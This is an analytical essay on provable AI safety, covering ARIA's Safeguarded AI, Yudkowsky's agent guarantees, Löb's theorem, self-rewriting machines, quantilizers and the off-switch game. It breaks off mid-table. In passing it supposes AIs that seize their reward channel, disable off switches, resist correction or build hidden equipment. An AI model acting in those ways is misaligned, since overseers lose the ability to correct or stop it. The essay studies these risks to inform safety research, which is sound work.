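### The claim that proof is the only way

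Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, make the stronger claim that mathematical proof is the only path that guarantees safe and controlled artificial general intelligence. They also argue that physical, digital and social systems "can be precisely modeled as formal systems". Under their plan, machines throughout society would act only with a proof that the action complies with agreed rules.

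Tegmark and Omohundro illustrate the plan with a terrorist group that wants an AI to design a deadly virus, hires a laboratory to make it, and spreads it with drones. Proofs could stop the attack at every stage. The AI would not produce a design unless the design was provably safe for humans, chips would not run uncertified programs, and DNA synthesisers and drones would not operate without proofs of safety. They point out that even a superintelligence can't do what is provably impossible.

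This is true of mathematics, but an action that is provably impossible in a model may be possible in the world if the model is wrong. The claim about social systems is especially hard to accept given that teams in the Fragile Families Challenge could barely predict school grades. Tegmark and Omohundro are more cautious about where to start, recommending that requirements like "don't drive humanity extinct" wait until after easier ones, such as a proof that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials.

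Dickson accepts that AI can help people find proofs, but he expects only a superintelligence to help much with the models. He argues that a human-level AI would be like an additional expert, and experts have already spent millions of hours on physics, biology and brain scanning. This underestimates what several orders of magnitude more expert labour might achieve, which none of these fields has ever had. His argument is stronger where progress depends on slow experiments, because a thousand extra experts can't finish a ten-year study of patients in a week. Omohundro replied that AI was rapidly getting better at proving theorems, which mainly addresses what Dickson had already conceded.

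Dickson also questions how useful a finished proof would be to anyone else. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that companies or governments that distrust each other could check each other's proofs, much as verification has helped countries agree on nuclear treaties. Dickson accepts that people can check the logic but asks how they would know that the machine in front of them matches the one described in the proof. Its circuits might contain a manufacturing defect or a secret backdoor, and someone using a chatbot over the internet can't see the machine at all. He concludes that such proofs would require intensive, continuous physical inspections, which AI companies are unlikely to accept.

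Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal includes hardware that erases its secret keys when it detects tampering, so that a modified machine could no longer authenticate itself as the original. This would reduce the need for inspections after delivery, but somebody would still have to make sure that the factory had built the right machine.

### Whether a safe DNA synthesiser protects humanity

One commenter accused Dickson of treating the guaranteed safe AI framework as if it were the same as Tegmark and Omohundro's more extreme claims, when Dalrymple and colleagues had suggested only a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. The disagreement is partly about which requirement the proof should establish:

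| Requirement for the synthesiser | What the world model has to cover |
|---|---|
| It never makes a sequence on a fixed list | The machine and its software |
| It never makes a sequence that somebody could use to produce a harmful substance | How molecular structures cause disease |
| It makes only sequences that are safe for humans | Human biology and everything people might do with the product |

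The commenter is right about the fixed list, but Dalrymple and colleagues do have the broader ambition that the critics attribute to them. In another of their examples, an AI must reject all sequences that people could use to produce pathogens, toxic chemicals or other harmful substances. The world model here is the relationship between molecular structures and disease, and Dickson's doubts about biology clearly apply to it. Dalrymple and colleagues also propose a "climate agent" that designs interventions which verifiably stabilise the Earth's climate without harming ecosystems.

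The last requirement in the table comes closest to what Tegmark and Omohundro want. Hatfield-Dodds estimates that meeting it would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". An over-approximation could avoid most of the biology by treating every sequence as dangerous unless experts have established that it is harmless. This would be much easier to prove, but it would stop the machine from making anything new, which is what medical researchers want it for.

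A synthesiser that obeys a fixed list would reduce one risk to humanity, but how much depends on how many other synthesisers obey the same list. If there were 1,000 synthesisers in the world and 990 were proven to obey it, a terrorist group would need access to only one of the remaining ten, and a stronger theorem about the 990 would not prevent that.

Omohundro faced a similar problem when somebody pointed out that a hostile AI could build its own equipment underground or away from Earth. He called it potentially huge. His long-term plan requires all AIs to operate under a single proven infrastructure, and he considers the period before that the most dangerous. To prove that no machine anywhere is outside the infrastructure, he would need a model of what every government, company and criminal is doing. Narrow proofs can still be useful parts of a larger one. Anyone who models the spread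 of biological weapons could treat the verified synthesisers as components with known limits and concentrate on the unverified ones.

### Safeguarded AI and its changes of aim

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has tried to put these ideas into practice through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple originally directed. The programme has a budget of £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. In 2024, Innovate UK's *Safeguarded AI* described the programme's aim as a "gatekeeper", an AI that would use scientific world models and proofs to reduce the risks of other AIs. The gatekeeper was meant to provide guarantees like those people expect for nuclear power and passenger aviation.

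Dalrymple has since cancelled the selection of a team to develop specialised AI for the gatekeeper. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explained that every new leading model had been more capable than he expected, and that he thought ordinary commercial models would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. Nora Ammann later took over as the programme's director, and Dalrymple became a technical advisor.

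The updated plan in Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026) moves the £18 million reserved for that work to an open-source toolkit for modelling and verification. It also drops the original goal of building a consensus that powerful AI should run only behind gatekeepers, because a timely international agreement now seems less likely. The new goal is to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

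ARIA also dropped a planned round of funding for AI that controls physical systems. It says the speed of AI progress has disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. This matters for the whole approach because a gatekeeper offers no protection from an AI that anyone can download and run without one.

In 2026 ARIA invited teams to build and verify security-critical components or to test such components by attacking them. It now funds eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. Their targets include software that contains AI agents and code that runs on millions of Android devices. In an American military research programme, seL4 and other verified components have already withstood sustained attacks by security testers, even on a manned helicopter. Ammann hopes that AI will make such proofs practical for much larger systems. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports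 using AI to write verified software but does not consider it a substitute for work on AI safety. He expects people to keep using machine learning, with its risks, wherever it works better.

ARIA made the change because of the speed of AI progress and the state of international politics, so it is not evidence that proofs about outcomes are technically impossible. But the change does postpone the programme's more difficult tests. Its earlier projects on physical systems will run to completion. One of them shows how much work modelling takes, as the team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains in order to model them.

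The programme runs until the end of 2027. Ammann lists Dickson's objection as an open problem. Someone who did not produce a proof needs a way to know that it applies to the system in question. She still hopes to extend the tools to power grids, epidemics and national economies. However, she writes that verification of scientific models, including those of epidemics and economies, may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. A model of an economy can be free of contradictions and still leave out the cause of the next crisis.

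## Proving what the AI tries to do instead of what happens

The agent guarantee is appealing because proving something about what happens inside a computer doesn't require a model of epidemics or economies. Eliezer Yudkowsky described this guarantee in the 2000s. In "Knowability of FAI", he proposed proving that if the transistors in a chip behave as they are supposed to, the AI running on it "will always try to be Friendly". In his informal version, the AI always tries, to the best of its knowledge, to get old ladies across the street and to keep nuns alive.

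Yudkowsky repeated the idea in *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), a list of his positions on AI. He wrote that the guarantee covers the AI's internal criterion for choosing actions rather than external consequences. He also wanted the guarantee to last through a billion successive self-modifications, which is more than tests could establish. If each modification had an independent chance *p* of corrupting the criterion, the criterion would survive them all with probability (1 − *p*)^1,000,000,000. For this to be at least 99%, *p* can be at most about 10⁻¹¹. By the rule for repeated trials, showing that *p* is this low would take about 300 billion trials without a failure.

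Yudkowsky had explained in September 2005 why he expected proofs to do better. Luke Muehlhauser quotes the explanation in *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. Yudkowsky argued that if the logic is consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten, because the steps are not independent sources of failure. An informal argument with ten thousand steps, each 99.99% reliable, has only a 37% chance of being correct throughout.

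### What the criterion has to contain

To state the theorem formally, somebody has to define "try to be Friendly" completely. According to Yudkowsky, the definition must cover how the AI learns a model of reality from experience, how it identifies the things that matter in that model, and how it chooses between actions. Write *h* for everything the AI has observed so far, *L* for the rule by which it learns, *I* for the rule that finds what matters and scores possible futures accordingly, and *D* for the rule by which it decides. The theorem then reads:

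> If the chip works as specified, then after every history *h*, even if the AI has rewritten itself, its next action is *D*(*L*(*h*), *I*(*L*(*h*))).

For the medical AI, *L* might turn patient records into estimates of what each drug does. *I* then has to find the patients in those estimates, which is difficult because the AI's model may change form as it learns. If the model first describes bodies as organs and later as molecules, nothing in the new version is labeled "patient", and *I* has to pick out the right collections of molecules. A poor rule might instead pick out the entries in the hospital's database, which are much easier to improve than the patients' health.

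*D* can cause trouble even when *L* and *I* are perfect. Suppose the AI can either save 1,000 people for certain or take a gamble with a 1% chance of saving 200,000 and a 99% chance of saving nobody. If *D* maximises the expected number of people saved, the AI takes the gamble, because 1% of 200,000 is 2,000, which is more than 1,000.

A real machine also can't examine every possible action. A treatment plan with 40 yes-or-no decisions has about a trillion versions, and a computer that checked a million of them per second would need almost 13 days. The theorem must therefore describe a limited search, including which actions the AI considers and when it stops looking. Proving that the AI takes the best action it has found is much weaker than proving that it takes the best one available.

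Even with all of this defined, the theorem holds only if the hardware behaves as assumed, as with seL4's proof. In one of Yudkowsky's deliberately extreme examples of what the theorem can't rule out, an all-powerful demon has tricked the engineers into mistaking a hydrogen bomb for a computer. A poor definition of "patient" is far more likely to cause disaster, and it could do so even if all the theorem's assumptions are true.

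### The four problems of 2005

In *Technical definitions of FAI*, his mailing-list post of January 2005, Yudkowsky divided the work into four problems:

1. Specify a class of invariants that a self-improving AI can provably obey.
2. Given such an invariant, design a self-improving AI that proves that it follows it.
3. Find a formal, verifiable procedure for translating a human intention into an invariant.
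4. Intend something good.

The AI's proof about itself may depend on a mathematical condition. Yudkowsky's example is a proof that the AI is stable if Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, is consistent. Few mathematicians would worry about that condition.

Translation is a harder problem, and it limits which invariants are useful. If the only provable invariants concerned the contents of individual memory cells, nobody could use them to express an aim like Yudkowsky's example, "implement the collective volition of humankind". If the translation fails, solving the first two problems makes matters worse because the AI will then keep the wrong aim permanently, as in his reward-channel example.

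Yudkowsky wanted the AI itself to help check the translation. It would have a formal description of its programmers as fallible parts of the process that created it, and would go through that whole process and report anything a human would call a mistake. He hoped for perhaps 90% confidence in this check, far less than for the hardware, where his model was Eric Drexler's *Nanosystems*. Drexler had designed molecular computer parts with a failure probability of 10⁻⁶⁴. If the translation has a 10% chance of being wrong, hardware that reliable adds little to the reliability of the whole system.

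A proof can't help anyone intend something good. In 2008 Yudkowsky insisted that programmers should give the AI a procedure rather than their own values. The procedure would work out what humanity would want on reflection and then replace the AI's code with the result. The theorem then has to cover the procedure first, because the final criterion doesn't exist yet when the programmers write their proof. The economist Robin Hanson objected that choosing such a procedure still means imposing one's own preference on everyone else, and that many people would see it as an act of war. Yudkowsky compared himself to someone who divides a pie equally instead of taking all of it. That is a fair reply to the charge of selfishness, but not to Hanson's point that other people never agreed to let him divide the pie.

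The early view still included outcomes. In the same 2005 post, Yudkowsky asked for an accurate model of the AI that places essentially all of its probability on "Friendly" outcomes. He may have used "outcomes" to mean only what the AI turns into, because he said the assurance depends on the AI's starting data, code and chips, none of which describes the outside world. But he called the reward-channel theorem unhelpful because of what it would lead to, so he judged proofs by their consequences even when they proved something else.

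### Predicting the win without predicting the moves

Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* offers a way to predict outcomes from an AI's aims. Suppose Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, plays a weaker grandmaster. An amateur guessing the next move can only pick whatever looks best to him, so he would guess the same move for either player. His belief that Kasparov is stronger doesn't change his predictions about moves, but it leads him to predict that the game will end in one of the vast number of positions in which Kasparov has won. Similarly, a visitor whose friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city can't predict the turns but can predict that they will get there.

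The argument has three premises:

1. The observer can't predict the player's individual moves.
2. The observer knows what the player is trying to achieve.
3. The observer has good reason to think that the player can achieve it against this opposition.

These premises imply that the observer can predict the result without predicting the moves. The prediction depends entirely on knowing the player's aim and ability, and the premise about moves only makes it surprising.

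In chess, the evidence about ability comes from past games. Under the Elo rating system, a player who is *d* points stronger than his opponent has an expected score of

1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A lead of 400 points gives about 0.91. A superintelligence that directs a country's hospitals has no such record, so its ability is an assumption.

Some readers doubted that the example shows anything special about intelligence. One pointed out that nobody can follow a pinball's path off the bumpers, yet everybody knows it will end up in the hole at the bottom. Another replied that if we knew the probability of every bounce, we could work out where the ball ends up, but to predict how a game of Kasparov's will end, we need to know that he is trying to win.

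A third reader suggested a better comparison, a thermostat. If it is set to 20°C, we can predict the room's temperature without knowing when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather and how many guests arrive. The timing varies because the thermostat turns the heating on and off to keep the temperature the same. The premise about ability requires the heating to be powerful enough for the weather. If it can keep the room at most 25 degrees warmer than the air outside, the prediction holds down to −5°C but fails at −15°C, even though the thermostat is still "trying" to reach 20°C.

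A fourth reader mentioned a related problem with interval arithmetic, a method that tracks a range of possible values through a calculation, much as an over-approximation tracks a range of possible behaviour. Suppose a program repeatedly replaces *x* with *x* − *x*/2, which halves *x* each time and brings it closer to zero. If the method treats the two occurrences of *x* as unrelated, it makes the range 1.5 times as wide at each step. After ten steps the range is about 58 times wider than at the start, although the true uncertainty is about 1,000 times smaller. Somebody who sees that *x* is approaching zero can therefore predict the result better than somebody who bounds each step separately. For the same reason, knowing what an AI is aiming for could help to predict outcomes when a step-by-step model of society cannot.

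### From the chessboard to the open world

With an agent guarantee, we would know what the AI is trying to do. This is valuable because people otherwise have to infer what a mind wants from what it does, and a clever mind can mislead them. If the AI is also extremely capable, the chess argument supports predicting that the future will score highly on the AI's criterion.

In chess, people only need to know that the program will win, because the rules define a win and nothing else on the board matters. In the open world, side effects matter too. The visitor in the car can predict that he will reach the airport, but he can't infer from this whether his friend will hit a cyclist on the way. He doesn't worry about it because he assumes that his friend cares about cyclists too. People can't assume that an AI cares about anything missing from its criterion. The same argument also applies to an AI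 with a terrible aim, and the conclusion is then that the AI will succeed and people will lose.

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, contrasts games with the real world. A novice can't imagine every move a strong chess program might make, but he knows that it won't knock the board over. Even a perfect player of noughts and crosses can only draw against a human who knows the basic strategy. But if the program can turn some of its transistors into a radio and get onto the internet, it can offer a bystander $20,000 to punch the human. A machine may also use facts that people don't know. Someone in the eleventh century who saw a sketch of an air conditioner wouldn't recognise it as a way to cool a house, because he wouldn't know the physics involved.

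Forum participants debated the same question while discussing David Deutsch, a physicist who, like Popper, holds that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge. One thought that chess refutes Deutsch, because we can know that Kasparov will beat us without knowing how, and so can also know that an AI will save or destroy us without knowing what it will discover. A defender of Deutsch replied that chess programs don't create new knowledge. He granted that human players do, and that people can predict small amounts of new knowledge in narrow fields, as when a writer predicts that she will finish her book. But he denied that this helps with large-scale predictions that depend on entirely new types of knowledge.

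His opponent answered that he could predict that Brandon Sanderson's next fantasy novel would sell well, and that Sanderson would beat him in a writing contest, even though he couldn't write such a novel himself. The defender replied that novelists are familiar to us, and that the less we know about how somebody works and in what tradition, the less we can usefully predict.

Deutsch's defender is right that familiarity matters, but mainly for judging ability. If we know the AI's aim, and the AI is far more capable than everyone who might oppose it, the type of knowledge it uses to succeed makes little difference. New knowledge matters more for what the criterion leaves out. An AI that discovers new chemistry might cure a disease in a way that poisons the sea, whereas a novelist's discoveries about plot are unlikely to hurt anybody. Opposition also matters, because if two superintelligences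 have incompatible aims, at least one will fail, and we can't tell which from a proof about either one's criterion.

### Whether to attempt the proof

The forum critic who preferred testing also noted that ordinary AI projects had never proved anything of this kind, and that their results were typically helpful and benign. That was reasonable evidence about systems of that time, but we can infer little from it about a system that could prevent people from correcting it.

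Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, objected to trying to solve Friendliness before having a concrete AI design. He thought that anybody who did this would probably miss important things, and would also take so long that somebody else would build the first powerful AI. Another participant replied that there is no point in getting there faster unless you know that your plan leads to a good outcome. This is a good argument against hurrying with a bad plan, but it doesn't show how to stop a less careful competitor. Legg's point about design is also strong, because nobody can start proving a theorem about *L*, *I* and *D* without knowing what those rules look like in a working system.

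In *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea (and Why I Don’t Buy It)*, Goertzel (2010), a former research director of the institute, went further and rejected the claim that advanced AI without a proof of safety is highly likely to end the human race. He took the argument for this claim to rest on several premises, including that a slightly wrong copy of human values would be disastrous and that a "hard takeoff", in which an AI rapidly improves itself beyond human control, is fairly likely. He considered human values fairly robust because they have always changed. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but very unlikely before an AI had obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent human.

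In the full essay, published by IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he also doubts that a proof is feasible. His reasons differ in strength:

- Physicists may revise the laws of physics, and a proof based on the old laws would then lose its relevance. For an agent guarantee this is a minor worry, because new physics would have to change how existing chips behave.
- Aliens might be waiting to eat us once our IQ reaches 333, and no formal proof can exclude this. The example counts against outcome guarantees, but an agent guarantee makes no claim about aliens.
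- Human values are fuzzy and constantly shifting, and people grasp them mostly through experience and empathy, so nobody may be able to turn them into a precise goal. This is Yudkowsky's translation problem, and Goertzel's best argument.
- A highly intelligent system with realistic computing power probably has to be fundamentally unpredictable. He bases this on neuroscience and his own design work, and presents it as a strong suspicion.

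As the chess argument shows, unpredictable actions alone would not matter. The suspicion is a serious objection only if the criterion is also unpredictable, for example because the system's goals emerge from the interaction of many parts and nobody wrote them down. Goertzel saw his own design, GOLEM, as a possible path to provable safety, but it needed far too much computing power to be practical.

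He proposed building early systems such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, studying their ethics empirically, and using the results to develop a theory. Humanity could then decide whether to go on to superhuman AI, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to guard against dangerous technology. He also considered the harm of waiting, since advanced AI could cure diseases that kill people every day. Whether his plan is safer than waiting for a proof depends largely on how suddenly AI becomes powerful. If progress is gradual, people can learn from harmless failures. But if the early systems behave well only because they are weak, as in the smiling faces example, a theory based on them will not predict how AI behaves once it is powerful.

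ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme is now a partial exception to the claim that no AI project tries to prove such things. But Dalrymple (2023) acknowledged at the outset that there was no known technical solution, and his approach relies on a world model, which proofs about what the AI tries to do were meant to avoid.

### When the proof or its definitions are wrong

In a 2013 post, Muehlhauser, of MIRI (formerly the Singularity Institute), warns against expecting too much from proofs. He reports that MIRI's staff try to avoid phrases like "provably Friendly" because people take them to promise certainty. He thinks Yudkowsky meant proofs about the AI's internal structure, not about its behaviour in the physical world. But a reader later found that Yudkowsky had written "provably correct Friendly AI" in 2008 without explaining it, so the misunderstanding was not entirely the readers' fault.

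Muehlhauser compares the problem with cryptography, where the term "provably secure" has a similar history. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that breaking his encryption system is as hard as splitting a large number *n* into its prime factors. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, so the result shows that the system is secure only if factoring is hard. In a simple version of the system, the sender encrypts a message *m* as the remainder of *m*² after division by *n*. Usually four messages give the same remainder, and anyone who knows two of them that don't add up to *n* can find a factor of *n*.

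Ron Rivest soon noticed that an attacker could exploit this by tricking the user into decrypting a message of the attacker's choice. With *n* = 77, the attacker picks 10, squares it, and sends 23, the remainder when 100 is divided by 77. The user decrypts 23 and may return 45, since 45² also leaves 23. The difference between 45 and 10 is 35, and the largest number that divides both 35 and 77 is 7, so the attacker now has a factor of *n* and can read everything. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't cover an attacker who can get chosen messages decrypted. Other attackers have worked out secrets from a system's error messages, or from the power its computer consumes.

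Sometimes the proof itself is wrong. In 2007 Boldyreva and colleagues published a digital signature scheme with a four-page security proof, and two years later Hwang and colleagues easily broke the scheme. The proof contained an error that nobody had noticed. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* argues that because even proofs are unreliable in practice, there is an upper limit on how confident anyone can be in any claim. *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* objects that Yudkowsky himself thinks people should assign probabilities even to mathematical statements, which would include the statement that a friendliness proof is correct.

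Both worries appear in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1*. Karnofsky quotes the forum participant Wei Dai, who feared that somebody would prove a design safe and then find that either the proof or its formal notion of safety was wrong. Karnofsky put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90% if the institute activated such an AI, but admitted that he had no tight argument for this. Machine-checked proofs largely deal with errors like the one in the signature scheme, but they would not have helped against Rivest's attack. An AI's criterion is also much harder to define than the security of a cipher. Muehlhauser agrees, because defining friendliness involves a lot of philosophy, and he considers humans notoriously bad at philosophy.

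He concludes that an AI with a proof might work, while one without a proof "definitely won't work". His examples support the first claim but not the second, since people use unproved software successfully every day. The second claim depends on premises that Goertzel rejected, above all that a small error in the AI's values would be fatal and that nobody would get a chance to correct it.

Muehlhauser also mentions that the builders could make the task smaller by giving the AI several layers and proving things only about the top one, which controls the others. For the medical AI, the top layer might use a verified rule to choose between treatment plans, while an unverified layer below it predicts what each plan will do. But if the lower layer wrongly predicts that a lethal plan is harmless, the top layer will apply its rule correctly and still choose that plan.

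## What has been proved about idealised agents

Yudkowsky wanted an AI whose criterion would stay the same even if it rewrote itself a billion times. Nobody has proved this of a working AI, but researchers have proved theorems about mathematical models of simplified agents. Some of these agents rewrite themselves, some limit how hard they optimise, and some let people switch them off. Each theorem has several assumptions, and the result often depends mainly on one of them.

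### A machine that rewrites itself only with a proof

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that may change any part of its own code, but only after proving that the change is worthwhile. It starts with a routine for dealing with its surroundings and a routine that searches for proofs. The proofs use axioms about the hardware, the machine's initial code, its surroundings and a utility function *u*, such as the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life. The search tries out possible rewrites until it has proved a statement of the form

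*u*(switch to the new program now) > *u*(keep the current program and go on searching).

The machine then runs the new program, which may replace everything, including the proof searcher.

Schmidhuber's main theorem is that any rewrite found this way is globally optimal, meaning that making it now has higher utility than waiting for an alternative. The right-hand side of the inequality already includes every rewrite that the search might find later, so the inequality would be false if one of them were worth waiting for.

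This step requires the axioms to be true, but Schmidhuber assumes only that they are consistent. An axiom such as "this drug is harmless" may be consistent with the others and still be false, and the machine could then prove that a rewrite that would kill people is an improvement.

The theorem suits a long horizon because a single proof covers all later rewrites, so there is no separate risk of misjudgement at each one. But the machine's utility depends on what happens outside the computer, so the theorem needs a world model, which the agent guarantee was supposed to make unnecessary. If *u* is total reward, the machine may also prove that it should seize control of its reward channel, as in Yudkowsky's example of the green button.

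The theorem covers only the rewrites for which the machine finds a proof, so it also holds for a machine that never rewrites itself. Some proofs should be easy. For example, doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is almost certainly worth the moment it takes to install the change. Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore any improvement whose value it can't prove.

### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

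A self-improving AI would sooner or later want to build a more capable successor that also relies on proofs. Suppose an agent takes an action only if it can prove from a set of axioms *T* that the action is safe. It is considering a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. The agent can't check the successor's future actions one by one, because to work them all out it would have to be as capable as the successor. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares discuss this difficulty in *Vingean Reflection* (2015), named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. The agent therefore needs a general argument:

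1. The successor will act only if *T* proves that the action is safe.
2. Whatever *T* proves is true.
3. So all the successor's actions will be safe.

The agent can establish the first premise by examining the successor's code, but it can't prove the second from *T*. Write □φ for "*T* proves φ". In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that, for any consistent or inconsistent system *T* that includes ordinary arithmetic,

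> if *T* proves □φ → φ, then *T* proves φ.

*T* can prove "if *T* proves φ, then φ is true" only when it can also prove φ. Suppose *T* proves this conditional, and add "φ is false" to *T* as an axiom. The enlarged system can prove that *T* doesn't prove φ, which amounts to proving its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent system can do that. The enlarged system is therefore inconsistent, which means *T* proves φ.

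For the medical AI, φ might be "it is safe to halve this patient's dose", a decision that the successor will face next year. The agent hasn't proved φ and may be unable to. If it can't, it also can't prove that φ would be true if the successor proved it. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in a 2013 paper on "tiling" agents, which produce successors like themselves. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls the inability to form this kind of trust the Löbian obstacle. Löb's theorem prevents the agent from proving, by its own standards, that the successor is safe, but it gives no reason to think that the successor would do anything wrong.

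One remedy is to give the successor weaker axioms. If *T*₁ consists of *T*₀ plus the axiom "whatever *T*₀ proves is true", an agent that uses *T*₁ can trust a successor that uses *T*₀. To allow a billion rewritings, designers could construct a billion such systems, each adding this axiom about the one before it, and start the AI with the strongest. But each rewriting would weaken the AI's logic, even as the rest of it improved, and the last agent couldn't approve any successor.

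Another idea is to find a logic that permits some trust in itself, but this can lead to the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent must press a button at some point, but it doesn't matter when. The agent reasons that it needn't press the button now, because its successor will make sure it gets pressed. Every successor reasons the same way, so the button is never pressed. In Alpern and Schneider's terms, the agents violate a liveness property, although each believes it has proved that the property holds.

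A more modest remedy is to keep one small part of the AI fixed. Every successor would contain the same checker, which blocks any action that comes without a proof in *T*. The checker's survival through each rewriting is an ordinary invariant, like those of seL4, and can be proved without proving in *T* that *T* is sound. People who believe the axioms can then conclude that the AI's actions will be safe. The AI can't draw this conclusion, so designers need a separate rule that permits it to build such successors, and it can never adopt better axioms. These limitations may be acceptable for an agent guarantee, since the people relying on the AI are the ones who need the assurance.

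The obstacle is also different for an agent that reasons with probabilities, because it needs only confidence in its successor, not a proof. Stuart Armstrong made this point in 2013 but didn't prove that such agents would keep their properties. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility, but they require the agent to have some faith in its future choices. An unpublished note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, builds on that work. According to the note, an error in the agent's knowledge of what it will later consider best carries over into the result without growing. But the error must shrink towards zero as the agent learns, and the note doesn't show that it will.

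Fallenstein and Soares doubted that real agents would base their behaviour entirely on proofs. They studied proofs because they knew of no better formal model of how an agent could reason about a successor without predicting each of its actions.

### Tests in place of proofs

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, kept Schmidhuber's idea of a program that rewrites itself but dropped the proofs. They consider it impossible in practice to prove that a change to an AI will help without making restrictive assumptions. A new tool for testing code, for example, may help one AI and confuse another.

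The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding program built around a language model. In each round it picks an earlier version of itself from an archive, preferring versions with high scores and few offspring, and that version edits its own code. The new version is tested on coding tasks and added to the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Over 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks from existing software projects, rose from 20% to 50%. The language model and the procedure for choosing parents stayed the same. The experiments ran in a closed environment under human supervision.

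*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates each version of an agent by its descendants. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), newer systems can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves.

The results show that self-modification can work without proofs, but a coding score doesn't measure whether a program still has its original goal. A version that wrote excellent code but had acquired a new goal would still enter the archive. The results also cover only eighty rounds, far fewer than the billion Yudkowsky had in mind.

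### Choosing at random among good options

Keeping a criterion fixed is of little use if the criterion omits something people want. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an AI designed to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash. An agent that searches for the single best action is likely to find one that meets its criterion but conflicts with human wishes. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a *quantilizer*, which optimises only to a limited degree.

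A quantilizer needs a distribution γ of actions that people trust, such as the treatment plans human doctors would write. It ranks the plans by its criterion, keeps the best fraction *q* of the distribution, and picks one of the remaining plans at random, in proportion to its probability under γ. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an exact definition, including a rule for plans that tie at the threshold.

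Keeping only a fraction *q* of the distribution makes each remaining plan at most 1/*q* times as likely as before. Write *Q*(*a*) for the probability that the quantilizer picks plan *a*. For any cost *c* that is never negative,

E[*c* under *Q*] = Σ *Q*(*a*)*c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) Σ γ(*a*)*c*(*a*) = (1/*q*) E[*c* under γ].

Suppose a doctor's plan has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 then causes one with probability at most one in ten thousand. Nobody has to define "disaster" in advance or know which plans are dangerous, because the bound holds for every possible cost. No other rule with the same protection can score higher on the criterion, because such a rule may not choose any plan with more than 1/*q* times its original probability, and the quantilizer already gives the best plans this maximum.

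The theorem relies mainly on the empirical claim that γ is safe. If one in a thousand doctors' plans is disastrous, the bound for *q* = 0.01 is 10% instead of 0.01%. An AI that learned γ by imitation could also misestimate how likely rare plans are. If its version of γ makes disastrous plans ten times as likely as they are among real doctors, the bound is ten times as high.

Making the AI safe in this way also limits what it can achieve. With *q* = 0.01, it does roughly as well as somebody who collects a hundred doctors' plans and uses the best. A cure that no doctor would think of has almost no chance of appearing under γ. To reach a plan that only one doctor in a million would write, the AI would need *q* = 10⁻⁶, and the bound on the probability of disaster would then be 1, which is no protection. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) leaves open the question of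 when such an agent could set its own threshold as it learns.

Over a long horizon, the guarantee can become too weak to be useful. If each choice can do harm only by itself, the expected harms add up and the factor stays at 1/*q*. But many disasters require a combination of choices. Suppose that making a certain pathogen takes ten laboratory steps, and that at each step one option in ten leads towards it. Somebody who chose according to γ would take all ten with probability 10⁻¹⁰. If the criterion ranks the dangerous option first each time, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 always takes it and is certain to make the pathogen. Quantilizing *n* steps separately can therefore multiply the risk by (1/*q*)^*n*, which is 10¹⁰ here.

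To keep the total factor at 100 over a century of daily choices, *q* would have to be about 0.99987. The AI could then reject only the worst 0.013% of its options each day, which is hardly different from copying people. Alternatively, it could choose one plan for the whole century, so that the factor of 1/*q* applies only once. But then somebody would have to supply a trusted distribution over hundred-year plans, and no such plan has a track record.

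### The off-switch game

A flawed criterion is less dangerous if people can switch the AI off. In 2015 Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong called an AI *corrigible* if it tolerates or helps people's attempts to correct it. They tried to add this property to an existing utility function. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) summarises the result as an AI that was, at best, indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

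Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead assume that the AI wants to maximise a particular human's utility but is unsure what that utility is. The AI is considering an action worth *U* to her, which may be negative. It can act at once and bypass her, switch itself off for a utility of 0, or propose the action and wait while she decides whether to press the switch. If she is rational, she permits the action only when *U* is positive. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(*U*, 0)] to the AI, and

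E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0).

Waiting is at least as good for the AI as either acting at once or switching off, so the AI never gains by disabling the switch. If it thinks that *U* could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better.

The result depends mainly on the assumption that the human is rational. Suppose the medical AI wants to distribute a vaccine that it thinks will be worth +10 with probability *p* and −10 otherwise, and the doctor in charge makes the wrong decision 5% of the time in either case.

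| AI's confidence *p* in the vaccine | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
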